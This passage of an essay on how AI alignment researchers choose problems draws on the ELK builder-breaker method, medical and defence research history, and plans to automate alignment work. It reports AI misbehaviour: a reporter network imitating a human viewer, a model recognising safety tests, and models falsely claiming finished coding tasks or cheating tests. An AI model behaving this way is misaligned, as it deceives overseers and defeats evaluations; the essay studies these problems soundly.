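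Wentworth writes that someone who flinches from the hard problems will always find a rationalisation, and that its details don't matter much for his purpose. The hardest objection to answer is that a researcher who has thought carefully will also have a reason to give, and if her reason doesn't count, nothing she says can clear her. Wentworth admits that this is unfair to the people he describes, and refers them to other essays for arguments about their actual research.

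Suppose half of all researchers flinch from the hard problems, the other half choose their work carefully, and everyone gives a reason for their choice when asked. Hearing a reason then leaves the chance that a given researcher is flinching at 50%. A critic needs evidence that is more common in one group than in the other. If 60% of the careful researchers can name a result that would make them stop, but only 20% of those who flinch can, then the chance that a researcher who names one is flinching is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 25%. Nobody has measured these rates, but evidence of this kind could support or weaken the charge, which a guess about motives cannot do.

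One later reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* thought 80% of it was a complaint from someone who likes physics-style research and finds that most researchers have different taste. Another found its account of researchers flinching from hard problems insightful but questioned the premise that they must confront the problem directly. This reviewer thought people with well-developed curiosity and taste could do great alignment work without trying to "solve the problem". If so, some researchers who seem to be avoiding the hard problems are following a sensible policy, although they would still need a way to tell good taste from a liking for comfortable questions.

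### Incentives and belief

In August 2026, Kulveit and Wentworth argued about whether people can resist such pressures at all. Kulveit thinks people's wants and beliefs aren't clearly separate. In his view, money, status and power influence the reasons a person finds for her choices, and eventually also change beliefs she has never put into words. He doesn't think intelligence protects her, because smarter people produce cleverer justifications.

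Wentworth said he could very likely earn ten times his current income in a capabilities job, but that he wanted to stay alive much more than he wanted the money. He has also trained himself to notice when he is drawn to status and to treat it as a trap. He thinks people who chase status usually end up with less power than they hoped for. Kulveit can believe that Wentworth manages this, but doubts that most people could.

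If Kulveit is right, recruiting people with more ability would help less than Wentworth hopes. They would be better at solving the hard problems, but also better at justifying work on other problems. A separate community would have incentives too, because its members would admire some kinds of research more than others. In the same discussion, someone told Ngo that his criticism of the field had gained him a good deal of status, so he too might be following an incentive.

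### The same charge against theory

Aschenbrenner (2023), in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, criticized the other side, describing Christiano's research at the time as "trying to solve alignment via galaxy-brained math proofs". He argued that basically all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, often through crude hacks and intuition, and he expected people to align these systems the same way.

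Unlike Wentworth's argument, this one rests on what has worked before, so it doesn't depend on a theory about why Christiano likes proofs. A theorist can also answer it directly by saying that engineers could tell whether a hack made a model more capable, but may not be able to tell whether one has made a very capable model safe.

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, came much closer to Wentworth's charge when she spoke to McLean (2024) for *Big Picture AI Safety*. She thought people in AI safety unconsciously wanted the solution to be technical, and had persuaded themselves that the best way to save the world was work they also found fun. Her claim is as hard to refute as the one about Carol, for the same reason.

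Both of Wentworth's mechanisms could affect theorists. A theorist who cannot solve her original problem may replace it with one that lets her prove a theorem, and her colleagues may admire the theorem enough to keep her funded. A theory of future AI may also go untested for years, so, unlike Alice, she might never discover that she is getting nowhere. Adam Shai, who disagrees with much of mainstream alignment research, warned that people easily fool themselves with philosophically beautiful ideas. He thinks anyone who rejects the mainstream should show what the alternative can do in a concrete case.

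### What practitioners say

McLean interviewed 17 people in the field between March 2023 and February 2024. Nine thought it had relied too heavily on certain theoretical arguments about AI risk. Four made a similar complaint about its research, though mostly about earlier years. One of them, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, expected current theory-only projects to do no better than past ones and doubted that Wentworth's programme would help with safety. Hubinger defended MIRI's older work, saying there had been no highly capable general models to experiment on at the time, although he now thought the best research was all empirical. Critics who forget how few alternatives there were can mistake such a choice for avoidance.

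The interviews also show how two people can each have a reason not to work on the other's problem. Ajeya Cotra wanted more effort on tests of a model's outward behaviour, which she thought could provide up to 85% of what people need. She noted that others hoped to get 100% from reverse-engineering networks, but she doubted there was time for the breakthroughs this would need. Hubinger thought that only reverse-engineering could reliably rule out deception. A handful of participants disliked McLean's whole project because they thought people in AI safety already spent too much time on theories of impact. Their complaint is some evidence against the view that hardly anyone asks what success would take.

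These figures are only rough guides. McLean chose people partly for their variety and seniority, and partly because he could reach them. Several participants criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available. He also didn't raise every topic with everyone, so if nine people brought up a complaint, the other eight didn't necessarily disagree.

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers. They generally did not believe that current work was on track to solve alignment, or that it covered the plausible approaches well. They were still most enthusiastic about interpretability and evaluations (tests of what models can and will do), and least enthusiastic about theory. They also predicted one another's preferences accurately. Berg and colleagues suspect that people favour interpretability and evaluations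 because progress there is direct, measurable and prestigious.

That fits Wentworth's account of selection, but a researcher can also believe that the field is failing and that interpretability is still its best chance. The ranking of topics is consistent with both explanations. Berg and colleagues also have a stake in the answer, because they work at AE Studio, a company that pursues neglected approaches, and they say these would probably fall under the unpopular heading of theory. *A layman-friendly summary of alignment research* puts the number of safety researchers worldwide in 2025 at 1,250. The survey's sample was about a tenth that size, and most participants were under 30. But they were volunteers, nearly all recruited through LessWrong, so their views may differ from those of other researchers.

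A more recent survey, *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, addresses the choice between understanding and usefulness more directly. The organisers asked whether people underrate research on how language models learn, compared with work on instilling particular behaviours. They polled a panel of 15 researchers and then readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, and planned to compare the two groups in a later report. One reader thought agent foundations was neglected because barely anyone was trying it. Another did not know how to answer many of the questions, because the answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on what the terms meant.

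*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* provides more direct evidence than opinions do about whether the field avoids its hard problems, because it catalogues the research itself, with about 800 links. Its compilers also guessed which alignment problems each research agenda would affect if it succeeded, which is close to what Soares asked. A careful version of this catalogue could show which problems few people are working on. But the compilers spent only about two hours on each entry, and someone from AE Studio pointed out under the review that the company's entry listed works that did not seem to exist.

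### The builder and the breaker

Christiano developed a method that makes it harder to avoid a problem unnoticed. After leaving OpenAI, he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and in 2021 he, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the method in their report on eliciting latent knowledge. A researcher plays two roles in turn. As the builder, she proposes a way to train an AI system. As the breaker, she describes a situation, consistent with everything she knows, in which that training would give a bad result. She doesn't need to show that the situation is likely. The builder must then change the proposal to deal with it, and the breaker tries again.

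In their example, an AI system operates the doors and other devices of a vault that holds a diamond, and people watch through a camera. Part of the system is a predictor, a network that has learned to predict what the camera will show after any series of actions. The system chooses actions that lead to a video people like. In some of these videos, the diamond seems to be in its place only because a thief has put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor may have to represent the picture to get the video right, but the people watching cannot tell that the picture is there.

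The builder's first proposal is to add a reporter, another network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People train it on cases where they are sure of the answer. The breaker replies that the reporter could learn to translate the information in the predictor's activations into answers, or it could learn to give the answer that a person watching the video would believe.

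| Situation | Reporter that translates the predictor's knowledge | Reporter that imitates a human viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Training: the diamond is safe and visible | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Training: a thief takes it in full view | "No" | "No" |
| Later: a thief takes it and leaves a picture | "No" | "Yes" |

Both reporters get full marks in training, so training doesn't favour the truthful one. The builder might next give people AI assistants to help them investigate harder cases, and train the reporter on those cases too. The breaker then imagines a reporter that has learned to imitate these people, and a theft too complicated for them to understand even with their assistants. The builder might also penalise complicated reporters, hoping that translating the predictor's concepts is simpler than simulating a person. But those concepts could be so unlike ours that translating them is more complicated.

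The researcher may reach this point in an afternoon without training a network, so the method can reveal early that the hard part of a plan has failed. It also prevents Carol from avoiding the hard part. If she assumes that nobody tampers with the sensors, the breaker can describe a case in which somebody does. She can keep the assumption, but she has to state it as a limit on what her proposal achieves.

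The builder-breaker method has two drawbacks. A training method might work on every system that people build and still fail in some situation that a breaker can imagine, so a strict builder may discard something useful. The breaker can also share the builder's blind spots. Soares's objection to ELK in effect gave the breaker another move, in which a system gains abilities from somewhere other than training. A researcher who doubts her own impartiality could therefore ask her harshest critic to play the breaker. The critic would then have to describe a particular failure, which would be more useful than guessing at the researcher's motives.

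ARC tried something like this in public early in 2022, when it offered prizes for new proposals. It received 197 and rewarded 32, but none solved the problem. It then turned to "heuristic arguments", the work that Aschenbrenner criticised. These are meant to explain a network's behaviour from its internal numbers, without the certainty of a proof. In the vault, such an argument would give the usual reason the camera shows a diamond. If the diamond appeared on the screen for another reason, such as a picture, the system could raise an alarm.

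In 2025 ARC adopted the more measurable goal of estimating a network's average output from its internal numbers at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs would, using the same amount of computing. This gives the theoretical programme a clear test that it could fail, though passing would still leave ARC a long way from a trustworthy reporter. Christiano had meanwhile gone to work in government, but by August 2026 he was cutting back on that work to spend more time on theory.

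### Signs of avoidance

Every researcher simplifies, so a critic should look at what a simplification leaves out. In his diamond maker problem, Soares removed limits on computing power but kept the difficulty of directing a program at something in the world. If Carol assumes accurate sensors, she removes what made her problem hard.

Real cases are less clear. Soares's essay includes real correspondence with Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, who were working on image classifiers. The labelled pictures in their benchmark showed faces with words on them, and the word always matched the expression, so a classifier could learn to recognise either one. When later given a smiling face with "SAD" written across it, the classifier was supposed to detect the ambiguity and prompt people to specify which feature they meant. Soares thought this was a good tool but couldn't see how it would help with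 the sharp left turn.

Armstrong said the benchmark was a much simplified version of what happens when an AI's picture of the world grows richer and its old goal becomes ambiguous. After many years in the area, he had concluded that philosophy and mathematics had reached their limits, perhaps temporarily, and that experiments would lead to new theory. He also said the group planned to move on to other systems, including language models. The group seems to have deliberately narrowed the problem, even if Soares was right that the approach would not work. It would look more like avoidance if the group had spent the following years improving image classifiers and never mentioned the larger problem again.

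A critic can also watch how a researcher responds to a good objection. A researcher who has narrowed her problem on purpose will answer the objection, change the project, or admit a new limit. If she instead gives a new reason for the project each time someone refutes the last one, but never changes the project, those reasons probably aren't why she works on it. Smith and colleagues at DeepMind passed a similar test when they cut back their work on sparse autoencoders after a simpler method performed better.

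It is also a good sign if a researcher can say in advance what would make her stop, but critics should not demand this too early. Lindsey's group explored for a month or two before it had anything to test, and someone pursuing a puzzle may not know what she will find. She can still set a date to ask herself again what would make her stop.

The researcher with the test for coding assistants could do this on one page. She might write that her test covers only assistants that don't realise they are being tested, that those that do realise are the harder and more important case, and that she will spend every sixth month on them. If after a year she has improved the test four times but spent no time on the harder case, her colleagues can point to the page and ask why.

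## What medicine and defence research show about free and targeted work

A written page of commitments can show whether a researcher has drifted from her goal, but not whether researchers who set goals get further than those who follow their curiosity. AI safety is too young to have finished many projects of either kind. Medicine and defence research are older, and some of their arguments over free and targeted work were just as urgent. Economists and government offices have since counted the results of both.

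### AIDS and the call for basic science

By the spring of 1994, AIDS had killed 220,000 people in the United States, and the only family of drugs doctors had against HIV worked poorly. Bernard Fields, a virologist at Harvard Medical School, thought researchers had focused too narrowly. In *AIDS* (1994), a commentary in *Nature*, he argued that research in unrelated areas was as likely to bring the epidemic under control as programmes directed at AIDS.

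The polio vaccine had encouraged people to hope for a quick result against HIV, because scientists were able to develop it once they had identified the virus. Fields considered HIV far more complex. The Los Angeles Times editorial *New Approach in War on a Tenacious Plague*, which supported him, quotes him on the heavy spending on drugs and vaccines: "This may have been reasonable 10 years ago, but is no longer." He wanted more research on other infectious agents, on the first events after HIV enters the body, and on the infections that often kill people with AIDS. Fields had become known for studying reoviruses, which seldom make anyone seriously ill, so he was recommending research much like his own.

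Some of the activists with most to lose from delay agreed with him. A year earlier, Treatment Action Group's *Basic Research on HIV Infection* (1993) had argued that scientists must cross "a vast abyss of scientific ignorance" before they could design rational treatments. It also called for closer links between laboratories studying the disease and doctors testing drugs. But the New York branch of the protest group ACT UP still put a speedy cure first, and backed a bill in Congress for a focused research programme outside the existing agencies.

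Fields's supporters could point to two mistakes. Under pressure from activists, regulators had approved drugs quickly, and doctors had prescribed one of them, AZT, to many infected people who had no symptoms. Later studies found that it helped only people with advanced disease. In 1994 a government institute also seemed ready to spend tens of millions of dollars on human trials of two vaccines, although neither had any effect in the laboratory on virus from infected people. *AIDS Research Progress Stymied By Narrow Focus, Critics Charge* (Hoke, 1994) reported a broader complaint that leaders of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which controlled most of the money, had narrowed the research to HIV too early. The critics thought that only wider work in immunology and virology would explain how the virus caused disease.

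NIH then had an outside panel under Arnold Levine, a Princeton virologist, review the whole programme, which cost $1.4 billion a year. In March 1996 the panel recommended more money for projects that scientists proposed themselves, more research on the human immune system, and a rebuilt vaccine programme. It also wanted to reorganise the targeted research. Cox, a member of the panel's group on clinical trials, described the group's work in *OAR Advisory Panel Would Meld 12 Trials Networks into One*. About $250 million of the annual budget counted as research on trials, and the group wanted to merge the twelve networks that ran them. Benowitz reported in *Observers Praise AIDS Report But Foresee Problems In Implementation* that scientists and activists praised the panel's report. Officials were less keen, and Treatment Action Group complained in *Annus Mirabilis*, its review of 1996, of bureaucratic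 opposition to carrying it out.

In the same month, American regulators approved ritonavir and indinavir, two drugs of a new type called protease inhibitors. They had approved the first, saquinavir, in December 1995. Doctors combined the new drugs with older ones, and the American death rate from HIV fell by 47% between 1996 and 1997.

Companies had been developing protease inhibitors since the late 1980s, so neither Fields nor Levine can take credit for them. Fields warned against relying on the search for drugs nineteen months before its greatest success. But his advice was mainly about public money, and NIH could probably have followed it in full without delaying the drugs much, because companies were paying for most of their development. He was also closer to right about vaccines. A later version of one of the two candidates from 1994 went into large trials, which had failed by the end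 of 2003.

### Where the protease inhibitors came from

HIV makes several of its proteins as one long chain, which an enzyme called protease cuts into working parts. In 1988, researchers at the drug company Merck changed a single amino acid in the enzyme so that it could no longer cut, and found that the altered virus could not infect cells. A drug that blocked the enzyme might therefore stop the infection from spreading. The next year, Merck and other groups worked out the enzyme's three-dimensional structure. Chemists could then design molecules that lodged in the cutting site and test each one against the enzyme in a laboratory dish.

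This research was highly targeted, and it took about seven years to get from the Merck experiment to a drug that doctors could prescribe. Earlier researchers who were trying to do other things had made it possible.

| Earlier work | What the researchers wanted at the time |
|---|---|
| Peyton Rous shows that a virus can cause tumours in chickens (1911) | To understand tumours |
| Jerome Horwitz makes AZT (1964) | To treat cancer |
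| Howard Temin and David Baltimore separately discover reverse transcriptase (1970) | To understand how tumour viruses reproduce |
| Drug companies design molecules that block renin, an enzyme related to HIV's protease (1970s and 1980s) | To lower blood pressure |

The enzyme reverse transcriptase copies genetic information from RNA into DNA, the opposite of the usual direction. Retroviruses, including HIV, rely on it. Researchers at the Institut Pasteur in Paris found HIV in 1983 by looking for this enzyme's activity in cells from a patient. If the epidemic had come twenty years earlier, nobody would have known to look for the enzyme.

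The table supports Fields's claim that help can come from unrelated research, but not all of that research was curiosity-driven. Horwitz and the companies working on renin had practical goals, which they failed to reach at the time. Starting in 1964, the US government also spent heavily on a search for viruses that cause human cancer. The search found few, but it funded methods and trained scientists that were later needed for HIV research. Targeted projects can therefore add to a field's useful knowledge even when they fail, provided people publish what they learn.

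Like Flexner's list of successes, the table leaves out all the research that never helped anyone.

Fields's kind of research also produced a discovery in 1996. Scientists had long known that HIV needed more than one point of attachment to enter a cell. Several teams now found that it also uses receptors for chemokines, proteins that carry messages between cells. The reviewers at Treatment Action Group thought this was undoubtedly the most exciting basic research of the year. It didn't lead to a drug, maraviroc, until 2007, so the protease inhibitors mattered far more to patients who were dying in 1996.

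Fauci (2003), in *HIV and AIDS*, reviewed twenty years of research and praised both the effective drugs and the growth in basic knowledge of the virus. AI safety researchers would like to know how much basic knowledge they need before they can expect effective methods. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind thinks people already know enough about neural networks for practical work to produce useful results. Soares thinks researchers lack concepts as basic to alignment as reverse transcriptase was to AIDS. AIDS researchers were in a better position to judge, because by 1985 they could grow the virus in cells and had sequenced its genome, so they knew what they were attacking, whereas AI safety researchers have no misaligned superhuman system to examine.

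### COVID-19 and the cost of changing subject

In an emergency, scientists can also drop their current work to study the new problem. In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how well this goes, using 1.7 million US patents and about 26 million scientific papers published between 1970 and 2020.

To measure how far a scientist has moved, they compared the journals she cites in a new paper with those she cited in her papers of the previous three years:

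pivot = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a lists how often she cited each journal before, and b lists how often she cites each one now. The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a. Suppose she used to cite only three journals, 4, 3 and 0 times. If she now cites them 3, 4 and 0 times, her pivot is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. If she cites them 0, 3 and 4 times, it is 1 − 9/25 = 0.64. If she cites only the third journal, it is 1, the largest possible value.

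Hill and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Papers with the smallest pivots were hits 7.4% of the time, and those with the largest 2.2%. The penalty for larger pivots appeared in nearly every field and grew over the five decades.

These figures alone do not show that moving lowers the impact of scientists' work, because scientists whose work is going badly may be more likely to move. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at events outside the scientists' control. When journals retracted research that some scientists had been building on, those scientists moved further than similar colleagues, and the impact of their work fell.

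The pandemic drew in scientists from many fields, and many of them moved unusually far from their earlier work. Papers about COVID-19 were cited more than other papers on average, because so many people wanted to read about it. But among these papers, too, citations fell the further the scientist had moved. Citations are a poor measure of how much a paper helps in an emergency, so some of the rarely cited papers may still have been useful to a hospital or a health ministry.

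The people who made the first COVID-19 vaccines hardly had to change what they worked on. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had shown in 2005 how to alter messenger RNA so that the immune system would tolerate it. Researchers studying MERS, an earlier disease, had worked out how to keep a coronavirus's spike protein in the right shape. BioNTech and Pfizer built on both discoveries, and their vaccine was in use within eleven months of the release of the COVID-19 virus's genetic sequence.

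The penalty applies to anyone who changes subject, whatever the motive. The researcher who studies similarities between networks would probably face it if she moved to agent foundations, whether because the field seemed more urgent or because a puzzle there interested her. She therefore has a reason to look first for useful questions near the ones she already understands. Her test for coding assistants may be near enough to her current work, since both projects are about neural networks.

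Many people in AI safety came from other fields, such as physics, mathematics or philosophy. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) studies people who change discipline when they apply for a doctorate, before they have much expertise or reputation to lose. Even then, they face a penalty at admission. Those who enrol are less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional papers. The paper also finds suggestive evidence that a recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline removes about three quarters of the admissions penalty.

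This is discouraging for Wentworth's plan to recruit people with the skills of a physics postdoc, but the comparison is imperfect because newcomers to an old discipline compete with people who already know its methods. If Wentworth is right that nobody yet has methods for the hard part of alignment, newcomers to alignment have less catching up to do. They would still benefit from someone already in the field who can vouch for them and tell them what others have tried.

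### Long grants and short grants

A researcher can follow a puzzle for years only if somebody keeps paying her when she seems to be making no progress. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two American ways of funding biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, chose people instead of projects. It appointed them for five years, let them change direction, and was lenient at the first review. If it dropped someone, it reduced her funding gradually. A standard NIH grant was shorter and paid for a project the scientist had described in advance. If the project disappointed, she was likely to lose the grant.

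The institute chose outstanding scientists, so comparing them with everyone on an NIH grant would prove little. Azoulay and his colleagues instead compared 73 Howard Hughes investigators, appointed from 1993 to 1995, with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They used each scientist's earlier record to estimate the chance that the institute would appoint them, then gave more weight to prizewinners with a higher chance.

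They also compared changes over time instead of final results. Suppose the investigators each had two highly cited papers before their appointment and five afterwards, while similar prizewinners went from two to four. The estimated effect of the appointment would be one paper, because the investigators would probably have gained the other two anyway.

Howard Hughes support increased the number of papers scientists published by an estimated 39%, and the number in the most cited 1% by 96%. It also increased the number of flops, papers that did worse (adjusted for age) than anything the scientist had published before the appointment, by 35%. The investigators were also more likely to take up new topics.

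The number of flops rose by about the same proportion as the number of papers, so the share of papers that flopped hardly changed. The share that reached the top 1% rose by roughly 40% (1.96/1.39 ≈ 1.41). On these estimates, freedom produced more great successes without making the average paper much more likely to fail. But some failures never become papers, so the count misses them.

The method can correct only for differences that show up in a scientist's record. The institute's reviewers may have seen promise in a research plan that was not visible in the scientist's publications, so some investigators might have had the same successes on NIH grants. The appointment also brought more money and prestige, and the comparison cannot separate their effects from those of freedom.

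A funder of AI safety should therefore be careful about copying the scheme. The institute's appointees had already done excellent research, while many applicants in AI safety are new. The appointees also worked in biology, where a highly cited paper usually reports something that other scientists have been able to use or check. A paper about alignment might attract many citations because its method is convenient. A five-year appointment starting now would end in 2031, three years after the AI Futures Project's median date for an AI that can replace a company's programmers.

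A funder with less time could still copy the leniency. Howard Hughes reviewers would have been more likely to give Wentworth's Alice another term to work on her hard problem, if they already thought highly of her.

### Project Hindsight and TRACES

In the 1960s, two American agencies traced successful technologies back to the research behind them. They reached opposite conclusions about how much had come from free research.

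*Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) examines what the Defense Department gained from the about $10 billion it spent on science and technology between 1945 and 1963. Teams of scientists and engineers studied 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris missile, a torpedo and a navigation satellite. They looked for what was new in each compared with the equipment it replaced, then traced it back to its origins. They called each new idea, together with the work that first showed it was feasible, an "event". They documented 710 events, perhaps a third to a half of what a more thorough search would have found.

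In 61% of the 710 events, the researchers had been working towards the needs of a specific system. Only two events, about 0.3%, came from undirected basic research. Basic research directed at an assigned problem took about nine years to reach a working system, while undirected research sometimes took 20 years or more. In *Project Hindsight*, their 1967 summary in *Science*, Sherwin and Isenson thought the most important finding was that improvements came from many innovations working together. Only 10% of these innovations existed when engineers designed the earlier equipment.

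The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, commissioned a study in response and published it in 1968 as TRACES (Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science). The investigators chose five civilian innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and the video tape recorder, and classified the research behind them by whether it served a practical mission.

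| | Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies | 20 military systems | 5 civilian innovations |
| How far back the search went | To 1945 | About 50 years, sometimes more |
| Events | 710 | 341 |
| Share from research without a practical mission | About 0.3% | About 70% |

Much of the gap comes from how far back each group looked. Suppose a radar finished in 1963 depends on ten discoveries. Six came from free research, in 1915, 1922, 1928, 1934, 1939 and 1947. The other four came from targeted research, in 1951, 1955, 1958 and 1960. Someone who starts at 1945 will find five discoveries, one of which (20%) came from free research. Someone who starts at 1913 will find all ten, 60% of them from free research. TRACES found that free research was most common 20 to 30 years before an innovation. For equipment from the early 1960s, that means the 1930s and early 1940s, just before Hindsight's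 starting date.

Hindsight's defenders have replied that the teams found fewer events for each system the further back they went towards 1945, so starting before 1945 might not have added many. But the teams relied on old files and people's memories, which both get worse with time, and each team had only about three months.

A longer search would not have removed the whole difference. The Hindsight teams counted only what was new since the previous generation of equipment. An old missile and its replacement both depend on Newton's laws, so the teams would not have counted those laws even if they had gone back to 1687. The two groups also chose different technologies. Five civilian innovations are a small sample, and the foundation had an interest in picking ones that owed a lot to science.

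*Project Hindsight Versus Traces* (Lane, 2023) accuses the foundation of using very unscientific studies to discredit an objective one. But the Defense Department had its own interest. It reported that 95% of the knowledge it used came from research it had supported directly or indirectly, and concluded that it needed to keep asking for money. Its report claimed less about basic science than many readers assumed. Colonel Raymond Isenson, who directed the project, denied disavowing fundamental research, and doubted that anyone could have invented the transistor by looking for a smaller amplifier without knowing the theory of electrons in solids.

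The two investigations largely agree that free research can matter a great deal, but usually after two or three decades. Someone who needs results within ten years will get most of the new ones from targeted research, while also using free research finished long ago. If timelines are short, safety researchers are in this position. They can look for old results in mathematics, neuroscience or economics that bear on their problem, but work on a new puzzle will come too late if it takes 25 years to become useful.

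The Hindsight teams also found some research that fell between free and targeted work. Four groups of scientific events were especially important because so many systems relied on them: information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propulsion and transistors. Most of this research was independent of any particular weapon, but the people who guided it knew in detail what was holding design engineers back. Stokes would have put much of it in Pasteur's quadrant. These cases suggest that a safety researcher doesn't need to choose a specific application in advance if she talks regularly to the people who build and test AI systems.

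In some of the important cases, a scientist whose colleagues disagreed with his approach had to move elsewhere and find a new funder. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering took this as an argument for having several funders in every field, which fits Kitcher's case for keeping some people on unpopular approaches. Dissenters in AI safety have fewer places to go, because one foundation provides so much of the money.

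### Testing on patients

All the Hindsight systems worked, or at least the armed forces had adopted them. Engineers could fire a missile at a range and see where it landed. AIDS researchers could test a drug on patients, and these tests repeatedly showed that promising ideas did not work.

Researchers used to judge HIV drugs partly by their effect on CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, and AZT raised the number of these cells. In the Concorde trial, British, Irish and French researchers assigned 1,749 infected people without symptoms to take AZT either immediately or only if their condition worsened. The group treated immediately had higher cell counts, but after three years 92% of them were alive, compared with 94% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Although a low count did show that someone was in danger, raising it by starting AZT early did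 not help people live longer.

The trial showed within a few years that the cell count was a weak proxy. By the mid-1990s, laboratories could also measure the amount of virus in a patient's blood, which was a better guide. But researchers still tested whether the new drugs reduced illness and death. In one trial of 1,156 people with damaged immune systems, 11% of those taking two older drugs developed AIDS or died, compared with 6% of those who also took indinavir. The researchers stopped the trial early because the benefit was clear.

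Alignment researchers can run trials like this for the harms of current systems. The researcher could give her test to half the teams in a company and see whether they ship fewer faults that a coding assistant claimed to have fixed than the other teams do. For such problems, the protease inhibitors are an encouraging example of targeted research. But she cannot run such a trial on a system able to do irreparable harm. Doctors can use what they learn from a failed treatment to help later patients, but after a failure with such a system there may be no later chance to use what was learned.

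AI systems may also be harder to test than viruses. HIV can become resistant to a single drug within weeks, but it cannot detect a clinical trial and appear harmless until the trial ends. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did something close to this on Anthropic's safety tests. Human feedback training may also have brought powerful AI closer, whereas better AIDS drugs did not make the epidemic spread faster.

The findings about people are more likely to apply to AI safety. A scientist who changes subject can no longer use much of what she knows, whether the new subject is a virus or a neural network. Someone who will lose her grant after one failure has reason to avoid hard problems in any field. The evidence for targeted work applies less well, because the chemists, vaccine makers and missile engineers could all tell fairly soon when their work had failed.

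Safety researchers can at least check their proxies against outcomes, as AIDS researchers did. They could publish how today's models score on several safety tests, then check a year later which scores had predicted the trouble that those models and their successors caused. The tests that Sonnet 4.5 recognised would have done poorly on such a check. The tests that passed might not work on a far more capable system, but researchers could stop relying on the ones that failed.

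## Choosing topics when AI systems do part of the research

Unlike the chemists who designed the HIV drugs, an AI safety researcher can already give some of her research to an AI system, and she may soon be able to give it much more. She then has to decide which questions to keep and which to delegate, and consider whether anyone could tell if the system's answers were wrong.

Even modest help can change the order in which a researcher should do a project's tasks. Under Steinhardt's rule, the researcher should try matching components across networks before she writes her catalogue software, because the matching has the higher chance of failure per month, 0.4 against 0.1. If an AI assistant can write the software in three days, a tenth of a month, the software's rate rises to 1 per month and she should start there. The project then takes 1.9 months on average, compared with 2.02 if she starts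 with the matching. If she won't have such an assistant until next year, she should work on the matching now.

### Two arguments about what to leave to AI

Some people in the field go much further and think humans should work only on making the first automated researchers trustworthy, then let those systems do the rest. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes such a plan to criticise it. Under this plan, developers build AI agents that can write code and run experiments, and confirm that the agents are not scheming, meaning secretly pursuing aims of their own. The agents then help people show that the next, more capable generation is safe. That generation helps with the one after it, and people hand over more of the work each time.

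The argument for concentrating on the first step has four premises. The first is that AI systems will be able to do alignment research before they are too dangerous to use. The second is that they will do it so fast that anything people finish beforehand on the later problems will make little difference. The third is that people can recognise a trustworthy agent while it is not much more capable than they are. The fourth is that each generation of AI systems can help people judge the next one reliably. This last premise is demanding, because if each handover has a 95% chance of being sound, given that the earlier ones were, ten in a row have only about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰). Critics who accuse the field of avoiding its hard part think the whole plan continues that avoidance.

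If the argument is right, the researcher's test for coding assistants becomes more valuable, because much of an automated researcher's work is writing code. According to figures that Bowkis and colleagues cite, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on such tasks 45% of the time. Her puzzle about similar networks, though, could wait until AI systems can work on it.

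Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, also expects AI to take over research, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks people should still start work that they have no hope of making practical for decades. He argues that AI systems will be able to continue research that people have begun, and that people can direct those systems well only towards ideas they already partly understand. If nobody has developed an approach, people will have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about whether to pursue it. Nesov thinks this matters more for agent foundations than for interpretability, which is more likely to have uses soon anyway.

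The argument depends more on human work giving the AI direction than on saving time. Suppose a theory would take people 30 years, and they have three years before an AI system that works 20 times as fast takes over the work. The AI would need 18 months starting from nothing, or about 16 if it built on what people had done. Saving two months alone wouldn't justify three years of human work, but that work may be worthwhile if nobody would otherwise have known what to ask the AI for.

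Charbel-Raphaël, replying to Nesov, guessed that short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful. A mistaken theory could also mislead the AI. He wondered, too, whether theorists like Nesov's argument because it justifies what they were already doing. His factor of ten is no better supported than Nesov's optimism, but whatever the factor, time spent on theory is taken from work on existing systems or policy.

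Somebody must also choose to have AI systems continue the work. In the discussion under *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nikola Jurkovic expected the leaders of AI companies to make that choice, so he advised theorists to make their research credible to those leaders. Wentworth replied that researchers could use the models that companies sell to the public. Thane Ruthenis thought companies might stop selling their best models once those models became too dangerous or too profitable to share. Something like this has since begun to happen. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) could not test Anthropic's strongest model as a researcher because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research.

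Nesov's argument also depends on automated researchers being trustworthy. If they aren't, a well-developed theory would only give them a better-defined task, which they could still do badly or dishonestly. So he has reason to want some people, but not everyone, to work on the first argument's problem.

### What experiments can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), distinguishes between evaluating research by examining its output and by examining the process that produced it. A mathematician might accept a colleague's proof after checking every line, or partly because the colleague is usually right. A new AI system has no long track record, so people have to rely more on checking its output.

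Carlsmith separates empirical from conceptual research by how people can check it. He calls research conceptual when neither experiments nor formal proofs help much in checking it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test its predictions. Bowkis and colleagues describe an important example of conceptual research in alignment, which is judging what a proxy task, such as an honesty test on today's models, implies about a system that could do serious harm.

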